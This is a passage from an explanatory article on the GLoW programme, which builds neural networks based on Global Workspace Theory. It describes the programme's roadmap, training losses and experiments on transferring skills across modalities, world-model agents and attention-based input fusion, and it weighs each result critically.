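# The Global Latent Workspace research programme of Rufin VanRullen (ERC GLoW and ANITI, Toulouse)

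## What does the GLoW programme set out to build?

GLoW (Global Latent Workspace) is a research programme in Toulouse, France, that builds artificial neural networks based on Global Workspace Theory (GWT), an account of how the parts of the human brain share information. Rufin VanRullen, a cognitive scientist at the French national research organisation CNRS, leads it from CerCo, a brain and cognition laboratory. The European Research Council (ERC) funds it from 2023 to 2028. The group connects networks that each handle one kind of data, such as images or text, through a common space. It then measures whether the connected system learns from fewer examples, copes better with bad inputs or does things its parts cannot do alone.

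### The theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed GWT in the 1980s. He described the brain as a set of specialised modules, such as those for vision, language, movement and memory, that work in parallel. Their outputs compete for a place in a shared workspace of limited capacity. Attention determines which outputs enter the workspace, and these are then sent to all the other modules. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace at that moment. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives the example of a famous experiment in which people watching a video of a ball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Information about the gorilla may reach the visual system but fail to win a place in the workspace.

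Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later turned this into a claim about neurons. Their global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections makes it available to many brain systems at once. These neurons are densest in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortices. The sign of conscious access is "ignition", a sudden all-or-none activation of the whole network. When people view a stimulus that they only sometimes notice, magnetic recordings of the brain show a late burst of frontal activity mainly when they notice it.

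Predictions of this kind can fail without refuting the theory, which is one reason VanRullen turned to AI. In *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l'Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne*, he points out that a failed experiment may only mean that researchers matched the theory to the wrong neurons. The alternative is to build the architecture and see whether it produces advanced abilities. Success would show that a global workspace is useful, but finding out whether the brain has one would still require brain data, which the programme also collects.

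### Latent spaces, encoders and decoders

A neural network turns its input into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer. Usually, one of these lists is compact and keeps the important features of the input while dropping the rest. The set of all such lists is the network's latent space. Similar inputs lie near each other in this space, and directions in it can correspond to meaningful changes in the input. In one network trained on faces, for example, adding a certain vector to a face's position makes the face smile.

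GLoW's modules are networks already trained for their own tasks. The researchers normally freeze them, keeping their weights fixed, and train only the parts that connect them. This saves computing, and hundreds of ready-made networks are available.

The difficulty is that two frozen modules have nothing in common. The vector that an image network produces for a photograph of a cat is noise to a language network. So each module gets an encoder, a small network that converts its latent vectors into the format of the workspace, and a decoder that converts workspace vectors back. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, write the encoder of module $i$ as $E_i$ and the decoder of module $j$ as $D_j$. The modules' latent vectors may differ in length, but every encoder produces a vector of the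 same length. To translate an image vector $x$ into the language module's format, the system computes, in outline,

$$D_{text}(E_{image}(x)).$$

VanRullen compares the common format to a lingua franca. With a common format, ten modules need only ten encoders and ten decoders, while translating directly between every pair in both directions would require ninety translators.

### The 2021 roadmap

The plan for the whole programme comes from VanRullen and Kanai (2020), *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, published in *Trends in Neurosciences* in 2021. Ryota Kanai works at Araya, a company in Tokyo. They acknowledge that others had already proposed computer versions of GWT. Yoshua Bengio, for example, connected the theory to machine learning in 2017. VanRullen and Kanai argue that every component they need already exists and works well by itself. Their contribution is to choose the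 components and specify how they should interact, with the equivalent brain mechanisms in mind. They expect some of the details to be wrong.

The first component is a set of at least two specialised modules. These could recognise images, process language, store memories, control a robot arm or choose actions in a game. Networks that only classify their inputs could work in principle, but VanRullen and Kanai prefer to include generative networks, which produce an image, a sentence or a movement from a latent vector. Without them, the workspace could not influence behaviour, and the system could not imagine a scene that is not in front of it.

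In the middle sits the global latent workspace (GLW) proper, a shared latent space that belongs to no single modality, or kind of input. It learns by translating between modules. The usual way to train a translator is with paired data, such as images with their captions, but pairs are expensive and for some combinations do not exist. VanRullen and Kanai therefore rely mainly on cycle-consistency, a method from machine translation. The system translates a vector from module A into the format of module B and then back again, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original:

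$$D_A(E_B(D_B(E_A(x)))) \approx x.$$

The method doesn't require anyone to supply correct translations. It could work because different languages describe the same world, so their latent spaces should have roughly the same shape, with "cat" close to "dog" and far from "machine" in both French and Japanese. VanRullen and Kanai are counting on this also being true between vision, language and action, which is less certain than between two languages. Translating there and back can also recover the original when the first translation is wrong, as long as the second undoes the error. VanRullen and Kanai recommend adding paired data wherever it is available, and the systems the group later built combine four training objectives, some of which use pairs.

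The shared space should be about as large as any one module's latent space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all of them put together. Because not everything fits, an attention mechanism selects what enters. VanRullen and Kanai model it on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The workspace sends out a query, a vector that reflects the current task, and each module has a key, a vector that reflects its current contents. The workspace connects to modules whose keys match the query. An exceptionally strong or surprising input carries a "master key" that opens the workspace whatever the query, much as a loud bang interrupts someone who is reading. The paper leaves open how attention should learn to choose well, but the candidates include reward, survival and the accuracy of the system's own predictions. By 2026 the group had a working selector, though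 for a simpler task.

The workspace holds an internal copy of each module's latent space, which serves as the interface between the workspace and that module. Connecting a module means locking its latent space to this copy, so that activity passes both ways. Broadcast automatically translates incoming information into the format of every internal copy, including those of modules that are not currently connected. Information can therefore be available in a module's format without the module acting on it.

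VanRullen and Kanai give the example of a tiger appearing when the current task has already connected the vision module. The module recognises the tiger, and the activation passes into the visual internal copy. Broadcast immediately gives the language copy the vector for the word "tiger" and the motor copy a plan for running away. The system then flees if the motor module is connected and says "tiger" if the speech module is connected. If neither is connected, the plan and the word remain available but unused. Had the vision module been disconnected at the start, the activation could still have entered through the master key.

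Each internal copy sends its activity back to the shared space, which changes what the shared space sends out, and the cycle repeats. VanRullen and Kanai suggest that ignition in the brain may be this reverberation. In the artificial system, the same loop supplies the back-translations needed for cycle-consistency training.

### What the workspace should be good for

The roadmap makes several predictions, which are the standard for judging the experiments that followed. The most general is that the whole should be more than the sum of its parts. VanRullen and Kanai mean that connecting any module to the workspace should make it better at the task it could already do, and that modules should also combine to do new tasks. Improving a module at its existing task is hard when the modules are frozen, because a frozen vision network cannot learn from the other modules. It can only benefit from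 activity that the workspace feeds back to it, or from someone reading the answer out of the workspace instead of the module.

Much of the expected improvement comes from grounding, the process by which a representation gains meaning from its links to other kinds of representation. A language model treats the word "tiger" as a token that tends to occur near certain other tokens. The workspace would also link the word to the look of a tiger and to the urge to run. The link to action is called an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities that an object offers an observer. VanRullen and Kanai predict that grounded representations will make the modules more robust to inputs unlike their training data, including adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a network.

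They also predict transfer, in which the system applies one module's skill to another module's latent representation. An agent that has learned to act on one kind of input could then act on a different kind.

The most ambitious prediction is that the workspace could support slow, deliberate thought, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. Information is grounded automatically when it enters the workspace, but solving a new problem takes longer because attention has to recruit the relevant modules one after another, each working on the result of the last. If one of the modules is a world model, a network that predicts the effect of an action, the system could answer "what if?" questions and plan ahead. This part of the plan has moved more slowly than the rest. The abstract for *Guest Lecture by Rufin Van Rullen* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025) still describes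 System 2 reasoning as something the architecture "could open the way toward".

The paper's section on functional advantages does not mention data efficiency, although it follows from the training method and has since become one of the programme's main arguments. In a 2024 talk, *Deep Learning & the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen noted that OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and that Google's captioning model CoCa used 4 billion. A child probably gets far fewer than a million explicit examples. The comparison is loose, since a child also has years of unlabelled sights and sounds, but cycle-consistency can use that kind of unlabelled experience.

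In their roadmap, VanRullen and Kanai ask how many modules a system must connect before it counts as a "global workspace" rather than a system that merges two or three kinds of input. They do not answer, which makes the proposal harder to test. The group's first systems connected only two modules, vision and language.

### The programme and its people

VanRullen gives GLoW three aims: to develop multimodal deep learning systems inspired by the brain, to evaluate their use for machine learning, and to learn more about the brain. The ERC selected the programme in its 2022 round of Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers. According to CNRS, these grants last five years and are normally capped at €2.5 million each, and about 13% of the 1,647 applications in that round succeeded. Of the 12 winning projects that CNRS hosts, GLoW was the only one selected by the humanities and social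 sciences panels, which is unusual for a project that trains neural networks.

The work is also based at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, where VanRullen held a research chair before the ERC grant began. Since 2024 he has led a larger ANITI project, C3-PO ("Cobots with Conversation, Cognition and Perception"), which runs until 2028. A cobot is a robot that works alongside people. Nicholas Asher contributes linguistics, Thomas Serre of Brown University vision science, and Olivier Stasse robotics. According to ANITI's *Objectives of the chair*, VanRullen's track builds the workspace systems and Serre's compares perception with and without a workspace. Asher and Stasse both aim to build robots that can converse about their surroundings, Asher starting from language and Stasse from mobile robots. Airbus and the software company Linagora are industrial partners.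 The project's "high-risk/high-gain hypothesis", which restates the roadmap's most general prediction, is that the combined system should be much more efficient than its parts, even on the parts' own tasks.

C3-PO also rests on a view of language models that some in AI would dispute. VanRullen (2024), in *C3PO = Language + Vision + Robotics*, argues that a language model learns "chocolate" only from the words used around it, whereas people connect it with taste, sight and touch. VanRullen thinks that adding a camera to a finished language model does not fix this, because "language must be built on grounding" and not the other way round. The experiments so far are too small to settle the matter. They use material ranging from simple shapes and simulated rooms to real film posters with plot synopses, but none of them trains a large language model that is grounded from the start.

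Several younger researchers have done much of the building. Benjamin Devillers's doctoral thesis in Toulouse, *How to train your global workspace* (2022), deals with evaluating multimodal representations and learning them efficiently. Léopold Maytié worked with Devillers on linking images and text, then connected the workspace to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) added a world model to such an agent in *Multimodal Dreaming*. Roland Bertin-Johannet also developed the attention mechanism with Lara Scipio. The progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, credits three more people with early results: Nicolas Kuske on affordances, Hugo Chateau-Laurent on step-by-step addition and Mitja Nikolaus on brain scans.

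The closing slide of Maytie (2024), *Semi-supervised multimodal representation learning through a global workspace*, shows the team as of October 2024: VanRullen, Devillers, Maytié, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio, Chateau-Laurent and Nikolaus. The team has probably changed since, as the group advertised several doctoral and postdoctoral posts for autumn 2025. The group's code is public and includes ruflab's *Shimmer*, a small library for building a global workspace, with tutorials for connecting one's own modules.

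## Can a shared workspace link images and words from few matched examples?

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen built the group's first working system in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. It connects one vision module to one language module. They measured how many matched examples the connection needs and tested whether a skill learned from pictures also works on words.

The vision module is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers (12 in the main experiments) and rebuilds the picture from them. The language side uses either a list of exact attributes, such as position and colour, which the team calls "proto-language", or, in the harder version, an English sentence. The language model BERT turns the sentence into 768 numbers, and a second VAE compresses these to 12. Both modules stay frozen, and the encoders and decoders that connect them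 have only a few layers.

### Four training losses

The system is trained to reduce four losses, which are numbers that measure error. As an example, consider a picture of a medium-sized, light green triangle near the bottom of the frame, pointing northeast. The vision module's latent vector for the picture is $x$, and the language module's latent vector for its caption is $y$. The encoder and decoder are $E_v$ and $D_v$ for vision, and $E_t$ and $D_t$ for text.

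The translation loss checks whether the system can turn the picture into its caption. It measures how far the translated vector, $D_t(E_v(x))$, is from $y$, does the same in the other direction, and averages the two:

$$L_{tr} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|D_t(E_v(x)) - y\|^2 + \|D_v(E_t(y)) - x\|^2\right).$$

The contrastive loss compares picture and caption inside the workspace. The triangle and its own caption should produce vectors that point the same way, while the triangle and the caption of a red egg should produce vectors at right angles. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the workspace vectors of picture $i$ and caption $j$, then

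$$L_{cont} = -\sum_{i} \log c_{ii} - \sum_{i \neq j} \log(1 - c_{ij}).$$

The formula is schematic, because a negative cosine has no logarithm.

The demi-cycle loss needs no caption. The picture goes into the workspace and comes straight back out, and the loss measures what changed on the way:

$$L_{dcy} = \|D_v(E_v(x)) - x\|^2.$$

The full-cycle loss is the roadmap's cycle-consistency rule for the trip from picture to caption and back:

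$$L_{cy} = \|D_v(E_t(D_t(E_v(x)))) - x\|^2.$$

If the translation lost the triangle's direction, the reconstructed triangle would probably point the wrong way and the loss would be large. Both cycle losses are also computed starting from text, and training minimises a weighted sum of all four losses. The translation and contrastive losses require matched pairs, but the cycle losses can use any single picture or sentence, so a system with all four learns from both paired and unpaired data, which is called semi-supervised learning.

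Cycle losses alone can't teach the system which images and words belong together. Devillers and his co-authors illustrate this by matching the letters a, b and c to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. All six one-to-one matchings return each letter to itself after a round trip, so only someone who already knows the answer can say that a should go with 1. But once the system has the pairs a–1 and c–3, b must go with 2. The triangle could be mismatched in the same way. A system that swapped left and right in every translation would have a perfect full-cycle loss. Because the shapes appear equally often on both sides, unpaired pictures and attribute lists would never reveal the mistake, but a few matched examples would.

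### What counts as a workspace

The team wants the workspace to have two properties. The first is representation alignment, which means that a picture and its caption should have nearly the same workspace vector. The second is broadcast, which requires a decoder for each module to convert workspace vectors back into that module's own representation. A model trained like OpenAI's CLIP has only alignment, because it has an encoder for each modality but no decoders.

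A system can also translate without having a workspace. When translation is the only loss, the vision encoder and text decoder can behave as one direct translator, and the text encoder and vision decoder as another. Nothing makes the two encoders use the same code in the middle. The contrastive loss does this explicitly. In theory, translation and demi-cycle losses together can do it too, because if both reach zero then

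$$D_t(E_v(x)) = y = D_t(E_t(y)),$$

and the picture and caption must share a workspace vector unless the decoder gives the same output for two different vectors. When the team trained a version on just these two losses, it became partly aligned, though less so than with the contrastive loss.

By switching losses on and off, the team could test the workspace and the cycles separately:

| Version | Losses | Explicitly trains alignment | Has decoders | Uses unpaired data |
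|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | translation | no | yes | no |
| Translation with cycles | translation, full cycle | no | yes | yes |
| Workspace without cycles | translation, contrastive | yes | yes | no |
| Full workspace | all four | yes | yes | yes |
| CLIP-like | contrastive | yes | no | no |

### How many pairs the cycle losses save

Most of the experiments use Simple Shapes, a dataset of 500,000 small pictures that the team generated. Each shows an egg, an isosceles triangle or a diamond of random size, position, rotation and colour on a black background. A program writes the English captions. To make them varied, the team first collected 100 descriptions from people and then gave the program 39 choices to make per sentence, including word order and synonyms.

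The team trained each version with between 50 and 500,000 matched pairs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. With attribute lists, training on 5,000 pairs with the cycle losses gave about the same translation accuracy as training on 30,000 pairs without them, a sixfold reduction. With English sentences, the reduction was 4.5-fold. English is harder because several sentences can fit one picture, and one sentence can fit several slightly different pictures.

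The second dataset, Factory, has 200,000 larger images of a simulated factory floor on which only a table changes position, direction and colour. On this dataset, training with the cycle losses on 200 matched pairs worked as well as training without them on about seven times as many. With English, the cycle losses reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 4.3. The sevenfold figure is a best case, taken at the number of pairs where the cycle losses helped most.

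The cycle losses do not need much unpaired data either. With 5,000 pairs, performance on Simple Shapes levelled off once the dataset held about 50,000 examples in total. On Factory, with 200 pairs, about 10,000 were enough.

CORDIS and VanRullen's French article both cite this study for a 5 to 10 times reduction in the matched pairs needed, but the study's own range of roughly 4 to 7 is safer to use. Even that range rests on a single training run per version, which the team attributes to limited computing resources. The full workspace also had a tuning advantage. The team tried three weights for each extra loss and kept the best, which allowed up to 27 combinations for the full workspace and one for translation only. This probably doesn't explain the result, because translation with cycles had only three settings and reduced the pairs needed by a similar amount.

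That comparison also means the reduction in matched examples does not depend on a workspace, since it appears whether or not the two encoders share a code. The cycle losses require translation in both directions, which a pair of direct translators provides.

The contrastive loss on new examples gave a different pattern, with good alignment only in the workspace versions. This is largely by design, since the team trained those versions to align. The test does show that alignment extends to pictures and captions outside the training set, and the partial alignment from translation and demi-cycle losses is a less circular result. But testing whether a workspace is useful requires a task it was not trained on.

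### Transferring a skill from images to text

The team's main test of this kind is an odd-one-out game in which the system gets three pictures. Two share at least one attribute, such as shape or colour, and the third differs from both in every attribute. The researchers froze the encoders and trained a small classifier to pick the odd picture from the three encoded vectors. They then tested the classifier, with no further training, on three descriptions or on two descriptions and a picture.

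The workspace made little difference when the game used pictures. Given roughly 10,000 pairs or more, every version the team tested, with or without a workspace, beat a network of the same size trained specifically for the game. When the input changed to text, only the versions with a workspace kept the skill. The others did much worse, though they stayed above the one-in-three chance level. The team suspects that they were choosing whichever vector lay farthest from the other two, which can partly work even with unaligned codes.

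In this experiment, cycle losses reduce the number of matched pairs needed, while the workspace makes transfer possible even without cycle losses. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues later summarised the ablations similarly, crediting the cycles with reducing the need for pairs and broadcast with better generalisation than contrastive training alone.

The value of broadcast is clearest in a shape-classification test. For each of the three shapes, the researchers averaged the workspace vectors of 100 captions to make a reference vector. They then assigned each picture to the shape with the most similar reference, without training a classifier. With 500,000 pairs each, the full workspace was right 98.6% of the time, the workspace without cycles 97.5% and the CLIP-like version 87.2%. Most of the improvement over the CLIP-like version therefore came from adding translation and its decoders. In a harder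 test, the team averaged the captions before they entered the workspace. The scores fell to 84.8%, 74.0% and 59.5%, and the cycles made a larger difference.

A likely reason is that contrastive training does not require an encoder to keep details that are missing from the other modality or not needed to tell pairs apart. Training a decoder to reconstruct the input from the encoder's output forces the encoder to keep them.

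Simple Shapes is an easy dataset, so the team also used COCO Captions, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. They used a standard image classifier, ResNet50, and a text encoder called BGE as the modules. In the retrieval task, the system must find the right caption for a photograph among those of 1,000 images, or the reverse. The full workspace did slightly better than the CLIP-like version, ranking a correct caption in its top five for 65.1% of photographs, against 62.5%. Both versions learned from the same 20% of the pairs, but the full workspace also learned from the rest of the training set as unpaired data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

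In the other test on real photographs, both versions were trained on all the COCO pairs. The team then trained a simple classifier to sort the workspace vectors of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The full workspace reached 55.7% and the CLIP-like version 50.3%. ImageNet was new to the workspace, but ResNet50 had been trained on it, so the test measures how much of the vision module's information the workspace keeps. It keeps more with broadcast, which fits the explanation above, but the result does not show that language improved the system's vision.

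The baseline in these experiments is the group's own small network, trained with CLIP's type of loss on the same data as the workspace. None of the experiments used OpenAI's CLIP model, although CORDIS describes the classification results as an improvement on "state-of-the-art multimodal AI systems like CLIP". The group's baseline is the right comparison for measuring what the extra losses add, but it gives little evidence of how the workspace would perform against a large commercial system.

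### Transferring a policy between attributes and images

Unlike choosing one picture out of three, controlling something requires an agent to make many decisions in a row, and a small error in reading the scene can affect all the later ones. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) tested whether transfer between modalities still works in this setting. They first trained a workspace on images and attribute lists and froze it. They then trained a policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, using workspace vectors from only one modality. Finally, they switched the input to the other modality without retraining anything.

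In the Simple Shapes task, the agent moves a shape one pixel at a time, or turns it by a small angle, until it sits in the centre pointing up. In Factory, it drives a simulated Tiago robot to a table. At each step, both tasks give the reward

$$r = -\text{distance} - 10 \times \text{angle},$$

so the agent loses less the closer it is to the goal and the better it is lined up. Hitting a wall in Factory costs 10,000 points and ends the attempt. The two modalities are not equally informative there. The attribute list always gives the table's position, but the camera shows the table only when the robot is facing it.

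Maytié and colleagues compared the full workspace with the CLIP-like version, the workspace without cycles, and an adapted AVAE. The AVAE, which Rui Silva and colleagues introduced in 2020 to transfer policies between sight and sound, consists of two VAEs with an extra loss that pulls their latent spaces together. Each model had either all 500,000 pairs or only 5,000 for Simple Shapes, and either all 200,000 or only 50,000 for Factory.

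The full workspace transferred almost perfectly in both directions between attributes and images in all four settings. The AVAE did so only in Simple Shapes with all the pairs, and the CLIP-like version did so in none. The CLIP-like version failed partly because its policies had not learned the task well even in the modality they were trained with. This again suggests that information was lost on the way into the shared space.

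With all the pairs, the workspace without cycles had near-optimal policies as long as the input stayed the same. According to the paper's account of the results, these policies still failed to transfer in any of the four settings. Its summary is milder, and suggests that training on pairs alone can be enough in Simple Shapes when pairs are plentiful. The stricter reading looks right, because the researchers repeated the Simple Shapes task with a different learning algorithm, A2C, and report that the workspace without cycles again did worse with both amounts of data.

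A workspace without cycles was enough for transfer in the odd-one-out game, but for control the cycles seem to matter even when there are plenty of matched pairs. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that the contrastive loss compares only the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. A picture and its attribute list could then count as aligned and still give the policy quite different inputs. Adding the demi-cycle loss to the translation loss pushes the two vectors to match in length as well as direction.

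Transfer is better evidence for the workspace than alignment scores are, because no policy saw the second modality during its own training. The two are not fully independent, since any policy would have to treat a picture and its attribute list alike if they had exactly the same workspace vector. The experiment also shows that the full workspace aligns the modalities closely enough for a policy trained on one to work with the other, which was not true of the other models in most settings.

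In Factory, policies that received images through the workspace also did better than policies that received the vision module's own latent vectors, and came close to those trained directly on attributes. This result bears on the roadmap's prediction that the whole should outperform its parts. The workspace had learned to connect images with exact positions and angles, which probably made these facts easier for the policy to use, though it could not reveal a table that was out of view. Because the vision module was frozen, the gain came from using the workspace's representation instead of the module's own.

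Maytié and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, more than in the earlier study. Only the policy's training varied between seeds, so the runs do not measure how much the results depend on the workspace's training. The attribute lists are also an unusually convenient second modality because they contain exactly the quantities that determine the reward. The researchers expect that using sentences instead would make little difference in these controlled environments but could be much harder in the real world. They suggest trying text and the robot's joint positions next.

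Devillers and his co-authors raise a related doubt about how closely two modalities must correspond, asking whether the method would still work for matching Impressionist paintings to Baudelaire's poems. They add that their system is not yet a full implementation of GWT, so its success neither proves nor disproves the theory. The system has two modules, and only one can write to the workspace at a time. The modules do not compete for entry, and no attention mechanism selects what gets in.

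## Can the workspace combine inputs, choose among them and work in steps?

The group's later systems combine simultaneous inputs from several modules into one workspace vector and can learn how much weight to give each input. The group has also used a workspace to apply one operation repeatedly, as a child does when adding by counting up.

### Blending two inputs

Each encoder still turns its module's latent vector into a workspace vector $g_i$. The system now multiplies each $g_i$ by a fusion weight $\alpha_i$, adds the results and applies the function tanh, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1:

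$$z = \tanh\left(\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\right), \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

All the decoders then work from the same fused vector $z$.

Maytié and colleagues illustrate this with two conflicting inputs, an attribute list describing a small red egg and an image of an egg of another colour and size. If the attributes have all the weight, the system draws the small red egg (translation in the earlier model). If the image has all the weight, the system redraws the image (the demi-cycle in the earlier model). With equal weights, the egg's colour and size are halfway between those of the two inputs.

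Training includes an extra fusion loss, which checks that each module's latent vector can still be recovered from the blend. For an image vector $x$ and the matching attribute vector $y$, with encoders $E_v$ and $E_a$ and image decoder $D_v$, it is

$$L_{fusion} = \|D_v(\tanh(\alpha_v E_v(x) + \alpha_a E_a(y))) - x\|^2,$$

and the same again for the attributes. The weights vary during training, so the decoders have to cope with any mixture. Unlike the cycle losses, this one needs matched pairs.

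Weighting both inputs equally makes sense when they are roughly right. If one is badly wrong, equal weighting produces an object that matches neither input, so a useful system also needs a way to set the weights.

### Practising in imagination

GW-Dreamer, which Maytié and colleagues built in 2025, keeps the weights at one half each. It combines the workspace with Dreamer, an existing reinforcement learning method in which an agent practises inside a simulation it has learned. GW-Dreamer's simulation predicts only how the workspace vector, which is ten numbers long, will change, and doesn't produce images.

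The team first trains the workspace on randomly sampled scenes and freezes it. The agent then acts in the real environment and records what happens. The world model learns from these records to predict the next workspace vector, the reward and whether the episode is over, given the current workspace vector and an action.

The policy then trains on imagined sequences. It receives one real observation and chooses an action, and the world model predicts the result. The policy chooses its next action from that prediction, and this continues for a fixed number of steps without further real observations. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the policy learns from these estimates and the predicted rewards. The agent then collects more data in the real environment, and the process repeats.

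The team tested GW-Dreamer on the Simple Shapes task, in which an agent moves a shape to the centre and points it upwards. They counted the real steps each agent needed to reach 75% of the highest total reward any agent achieved. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has no world model. The "VAE" agents receive the latent vectors of the two frozen modules directly.

| Agent | Inputs | World model | Workspace | Real steps needed |
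|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | images | no | no | just under 1,000,000 |
| VAE-PPO | images and attributes | no | no | 400,000 |
| GW-PPO | images and attributes | no | yes | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | images and attributes | yes | no | about 200,000 |
| VAE-Dreamer | images and attributes | yes | no | about 200,000 |
| GW-Dreamer | images and attributes | yes | yes | 20,000 |

The comparison with VAE-Dreamer is the most useful because that agent has the same frozen modules and also practises in a compact latent space. Compressing the inputs therefore cannot explain the tenfold reduction.

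However, the count of real steps leaves out the data used to train the workspace. VAE-Dreamer's modules were also trained beforehand, but only the workspace had learned from matched images and attribute lists. Standard Dreamer had neither kind of training. The result is best understood as reducing trial and error once a workspace is available, which would matter most if one workspace could serve many tasks.

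The paper's introduction mentions two environments, but the results cover only Simple Shapes, and the discussion lists the single, simple environment as a limitation. The error bands on the learning curves show variation between neighbouring points on a curve, not how much the result would change if the team trained the agents again. GW-Dreamer's final score was slightly lower than Dreamer's, so CORDIS's description of the group's agents as outperforming DreamerV3 is true of the number of steps but not of the final score.

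In another test, the team froze the trained agents and removed either the images or the attributes. The performance of Dreamer, VAE-Dreamer and VAE-PPO collapsed. The two workspace agents stayed above the 75% threshold and close to their original scores, whichever input was missing.

Alignment should make this possible, because removing one input should barely change the workspace vector. But the researchers had to signal the missing input to the workspace agents by moving all the weight to the other one. The other agents had no such setting, and their training had not prepared them for a missing input. On a real robot, a failing camera may keep sending bad images without warning, and the system would have to detect the fault itself.

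### Learning which input to trust

The attention mechanism that Bertin-Johannet and colleagues published in 2026 sets the weights automatically. Suppose that a film's plot synopsis has been garbled but its poster is intact. The system first blends the two equally to get a provisional workspace vector, $z_{init}$. A learned matrix $Q$ turns this into a query, and another learned matrix $K$ turns each input's own workspace vector into a key:

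$$q = Q z_{init}, \qquad k_i = K g_i.$$

The dot product of a key with the query gives that input's score. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot q}}.$$

The system then blends the inputs again with these weights. If training has worked, the poster gets most of the weight.

This query comes from the inputs, whereas the one in the 2021 roadmap is based on the task. Here the task affects the weights only through training, so the mechanism learns to recognise reliable inputs, which is simpler than working out what a new task requires.

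Other systems usually learn to select inputs and to represent them at the same time, so it is hard to tell which makes them robust. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues separated the two by training in stages. They trained the workspace on clean data with random fusion weights and froze it, then trained classifiers on its clean output and froze those too. Finally, they corrupted some of the inputs and trained only the two attention matrices, so any improvement at that stage had to come from better fusion weights.

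In Simple Shapes, the team added random noise to two of the three inputs (image, text and attributes). The classifiers had to identify the object's shape, colour, rotation, position and size. The other dataset, MM-IMDb, contains posters and synopses for about 26,000 films, each labelled with one or more of 23 genres. The team corrupted either the poster or the synopsis in up to four ways at once.

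The group compared its attention mechanism with two existing methods. GMU learns a separate weight for each feature of each input, and DynMM learns to choose among several ways of combining inputs. Learning to handle noise in Simple Shapes required training 4,544 parameters for the attention mechanism, 92,578 for DynMM and 113,340 for GMU. The gap was proportionally wider on MM-IMDb, at 0.06 million against 4.48 and 5.01 million. These figures count the parameters trained to adapt an existing system. Including the workspace and classifiers, the group's MM-IMDb system has 7.98 million parameters, more than either GMU or DynMM.

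All three methods did worse when the amount of corruption in the test differed from that in training, but the attention mechanism did best at most of these unfamiliar levels. It also gave inputs less weight the more corrupted they were. This correlation was fairly strong in Simple Shapes (−0.64) and weak on the film dataset MM-IMDb (−0.29). Even the worst corruption reduced performance on MM-IMDb by only 7%, so any selection method could help less there.

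The transfer tests are more informative. In Simple Shapes, the researchers trained the attention mechanism on one of the five classification tasks and tested it on the other four. It outperformed random weights by as much on the new tasks as on the training task. The same happened on MM-IMDb when they trained it on one group of genres and tested it on others. GMU and DynMM transferred poorly, even with new classifiers for the new tasks.

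The team also trained the mechanism with one input that was always noisy, then tested it on examples in which that input might be the only clean one. A system that had only learned to ignore that input would fail. The mechanism's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while GMU and DynMM did much worse, even with retrained classifiers. In a further test, the mechanism handled an input that had been absent from its own training.

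This is good evidence for the shared format. All inputs use the same key matrix, so a rule for spotting noise in images can also apply to text once both are in the workspace. The comparison with GMU and DynMM is less controlled, because the workspace had already learned from a larger Simple Shapes dataset, while those two methods learned from the noisy classification tasks.

### Does attention help when nothing is damaged?

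Bertin-Johannet and colleagues also tested the system on MM-IMDb without corrupting the inputs. A film's poster may reveal more about its genre than its synopsis does, or the reverse, so choosing how to weight them could still help. They trained the attention mechanism together with the workspace for this test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attention as the staged tests do.

They used features from either CLIP or BLIP-2, two models trained on images and text, and compared the workspace with CoMM, another method for combining modalities. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, falls when genres are missed or wrongly assigned, and counts every genre equally.

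| System | CLIP features | BLIP-2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace with random weights | 50.00 | 60.41 |
| Workspace with learned attention | 53.48 | 65.34 |
| CoMM with a simple classifier | 54.63 | 58.44 |
| CoMM fine-tuned for the task | 58.97 | 62.00 |

With BLIP-2, the workspace with attention beat every other system in the paper's comparison. The closest was BridgeTower, at 63.30. The team estimates that the workspace also took about a sixth of the computation needed to train CoMM. With CLIP, it scored below both versions of CoMM. The researchers attribute this to averaging each model's output into a single vector, which had 2,048 numbers for BLIP-2 but only 512 for CLIP.

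They also warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the workspace used the genre labels as a third modality during training. It did not receive the labels as inputs at test time, but it had learned to translate posters and synopses into genres, which is the task itself. CoMM and BridgeTower did not learn their representations this way.

The comparison between learned and random weights avoids this problem because both versions trained on labels. The gain was 4.93 points with BLIP-2 and 3.48 with CLIP. Part of it may come from avoiding bad random draws, and fixed equal weights would have been a harder baseline.

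### Adding by counting

In the work described so far, each input passed through the workspace to produce an answer or an action. System 2 reasoning also requires using the result of one operation as the input to the next. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, tested this with single-digit addition, keeping only the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2.

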